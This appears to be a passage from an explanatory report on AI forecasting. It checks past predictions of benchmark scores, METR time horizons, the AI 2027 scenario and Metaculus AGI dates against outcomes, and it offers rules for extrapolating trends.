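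The history of consoles is still a good reason to consider what buyers will pay for. Raffel makes this argument in *When will language models be good enough?*, using the example of supersonic passenger planes, which were possible to build but too expensive and too loud for the few hours they saved. He wonders whether language models will follow a similar path, because scaling requires exponentially growing investment. A player who can't see the difference has little reason to buy a new console, but a company that uses AI to write software or search for drugs may pay a great deal for an improvement that most people would never notice. The point at which AI becomes good enough will therefore differ from one use to another.

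## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some numerical forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters predicted benchmark scores that were too low, and progress has also been faster than METR's long-run trend from March 2025. Other forecasts were too fast, including the scenario *AI 2027*. Its authors estimate that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario described. Nobody can fully check forecasts of general AI yet, but forecasters have moved their dates by years, both earlier and later.

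### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would have achieved on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and used methods such as extrapolating trends and looking at similar past cases. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions for 2022 with the results.

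| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MMLU result was well outside the forecasters' prediction intervals, according to *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a question page on another forecasting platform, Metaculus. The error on MATH was even larger, because the forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025.

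The forecast of 12.7% on MATH was too low because Google announced its Minerva model on the day the forecasts came due, raising the record from about 7% to 50%. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast would have been too high, but the forecasters would still have been wrong about the following years. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a prediction about 2026, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by then.

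The early scores said little about later progress because few people had tried the benchmark and the models they tested had scored close to zero. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to Lambada, an older language benchmark where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

A year later, some forecasts proved too high and others too low. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, below the median forecast of 76.3% in Metaculus' *MATH SOTA in 2023-2025*. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low for MMLU. Steinhardt had published his reasoning in advance and named most of the sources of improvement, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

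The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

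| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four misses all resulted from the same advance in language models, so they are weaker evidence of bias than four unrelated misses would be. The participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-changing things, so the result only modestly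 supports extrapolating a fast trend.

More recent forecasts have also had mixed results. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people from the winter of 2024–25. They expected the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. However, they predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its regular panel was substantially underestimating progress.

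### METR's trend after publication

Kwa and colleagues published their seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. The table projects that time horizon forward with doubling times of seven months and four months. The four-month figure roughly matches the faster trend they found for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured or reported |
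|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 hours | 7 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 hours | 23 hours | about 40 hours |

The long-run trend's predictions were too low by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-5 and almost seven for Astra. Its predictions for the first two models fell within METR's confidence intervals, so the error became clear only with Opus 4.6. The last two rows are based on newer sets of tasks, and the Astra figure is second-hand, but neither problem is likely to explain a sevenfold gap. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted gave predictions that were too low by even more.

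The faster rate did better, though it was still too low for the last two models. Even people who knew about the acceleration tended to guess too low. In mid-January, the Planned Obsolescence blogger forecast the time horizon for the end of 2026, and by early March considered that forecast clearly too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

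AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates the pace of real progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario for each measurable prediction. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
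| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure of about 65% depends on how the team weighted the predictions. Averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%, but the mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The team preferred to average by category because it was less sure what a given amount of compute would achieve than how much compute there would be.

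The grade for time horizons depends heavily on the choice of baseline. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's original graph, which contained an error. In July 2026, the team raised its overall estimate to about 75%.

At 65% of the forecast pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to late 2028. The team expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and adjusting the 65% estimate for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

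The scenario's predictions for 2026 have also had mixed results so far. It predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is close to that. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the company's pace, it raised that pace about 1.8-fold. But the uncertainty range is wide, and the two measures aren't identical. Time horizons are further behind the forecast. The central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Astra's reported 50% horizon in September was about one week, and its 80% horizon must be shorter.

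### Why forecasts of general AI go wrong differently

Metaculus asks its users when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and, in a question that Anthony (2020) posted, when a stronger general system will. The table gives the median answers at different times, taken from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and later copies of Metaculus pages.

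| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Stronger general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecast date for the stronger system moved about 25 years earlier within a year and has changed little since. The date for the weaker system has moved later. Its median forecast was two years away in both December 2024 and July 2026, although models improved greatly on benchmarks in between.

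These movements are consistent because general AI has to meet several requirements at once. The stronger system must pass a Turing test in which a human actively tries to expose it, assemble something like a car from instructions, show expertise in many fields and pass difficult tests. If each of these four had an independent 80% chance of happening by a certain date, the chance of all four happening by then would be only 41%. Models can therefore beat every forecast in mathematics while the forecast date for general AI moves later because robots are behind schedule. Forecasters may also change their minds about how much they can learn from a benchmark. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many had moved their dates later during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance is, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune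 sumbră* (2026).

Several bold predictions of general ability have already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million reward each, in 2025, but none did. By autumn 2026, however, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The forecast for this narrow, well-defined task was about a year too early.

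Some forecasts are too vague to grade. In *AI #195*, Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and developers don't slow down, but also that they might not. He gave no probability, so no single outcome could count against the forecast.

### Where forecasters stand

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they concern different events.

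| Source and date | Event | Condition | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, autumn 2026 | AI can replace a company's entire research staff | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | – | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | – | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger general AI, including robotics | – | October 2032 |
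| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | Happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Same | Happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |

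An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. A further update in August made the team's dates slightly earlier. The autumn forecast is for a more demanding event but gives an earlier year. The team had moved its dates later during 2025, so it reversed direction within a year.

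The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a high standard for AI, which must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that such AI appears before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. They therefore give it an overall chance of about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) of appearing by 2050.

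### What surveys can show

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers put the date by which AI had a 50% chance of doing every task 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, which asked the same question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, and that none of the groups is especially reliable.

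Surveys are much weaker evidence of when AI will reach a given level. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The answers were 69 years apart. Since occupations consist of tasks, much of the difference must come from the wording. AI Impacts also asked some people for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year, because this choice can change the answers too.

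The Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later say that a given scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030, then wrongly reported the answers as the scenario's probability. The expected share and the probability can differ, because forecasters who give a scenario a 60% chance might still expect nearly everyone to choose it. The Institute corrected the wording after *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised it.

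In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so a good short-term record doesn't settle whose long-term forecasts to believe.

### Rules for extrapolating

A benchmark score is a poor basis for extrapolation when it is close to zero or its maximum. Forecasters did not predict the jump in MATH scores from 7%, and they overestimated gains on SWE-bench Verified when the best models already scored above 70%. Scales without an upper limit, such as time horizons, avoid this problem, but only while the tasks are hard enough to measure the best models.

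A forecast should cover no more years than the data it is based on. Beyond that point, according to Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the trend adds more error than future surprises do. For forecasts based on the faster growth since the start of 2024, the limit is a little under three years, and errors can be large well before then.

The growth rate depends on the starting date, so forecasters should use several dates and give the whole range of forecasts. In March 2025, doubling times of seven and four months would have given a time horizon of between 6 and 23 hours for September 2026. The reported value was about 40 hours, so such a range is better treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

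Forecasters should identify the input that matters most and explain how their forecast would change if it grew faster or slower. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" model estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI. According to Scott Alexander's review, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she predicted spending and hardware prices well. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, mainly on the basis of one study of an older image-recognition task, when the true figure was about 200%. That error was enough to ruin a forecast that was otherwise nearly right, because over five years algorithms improve 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.
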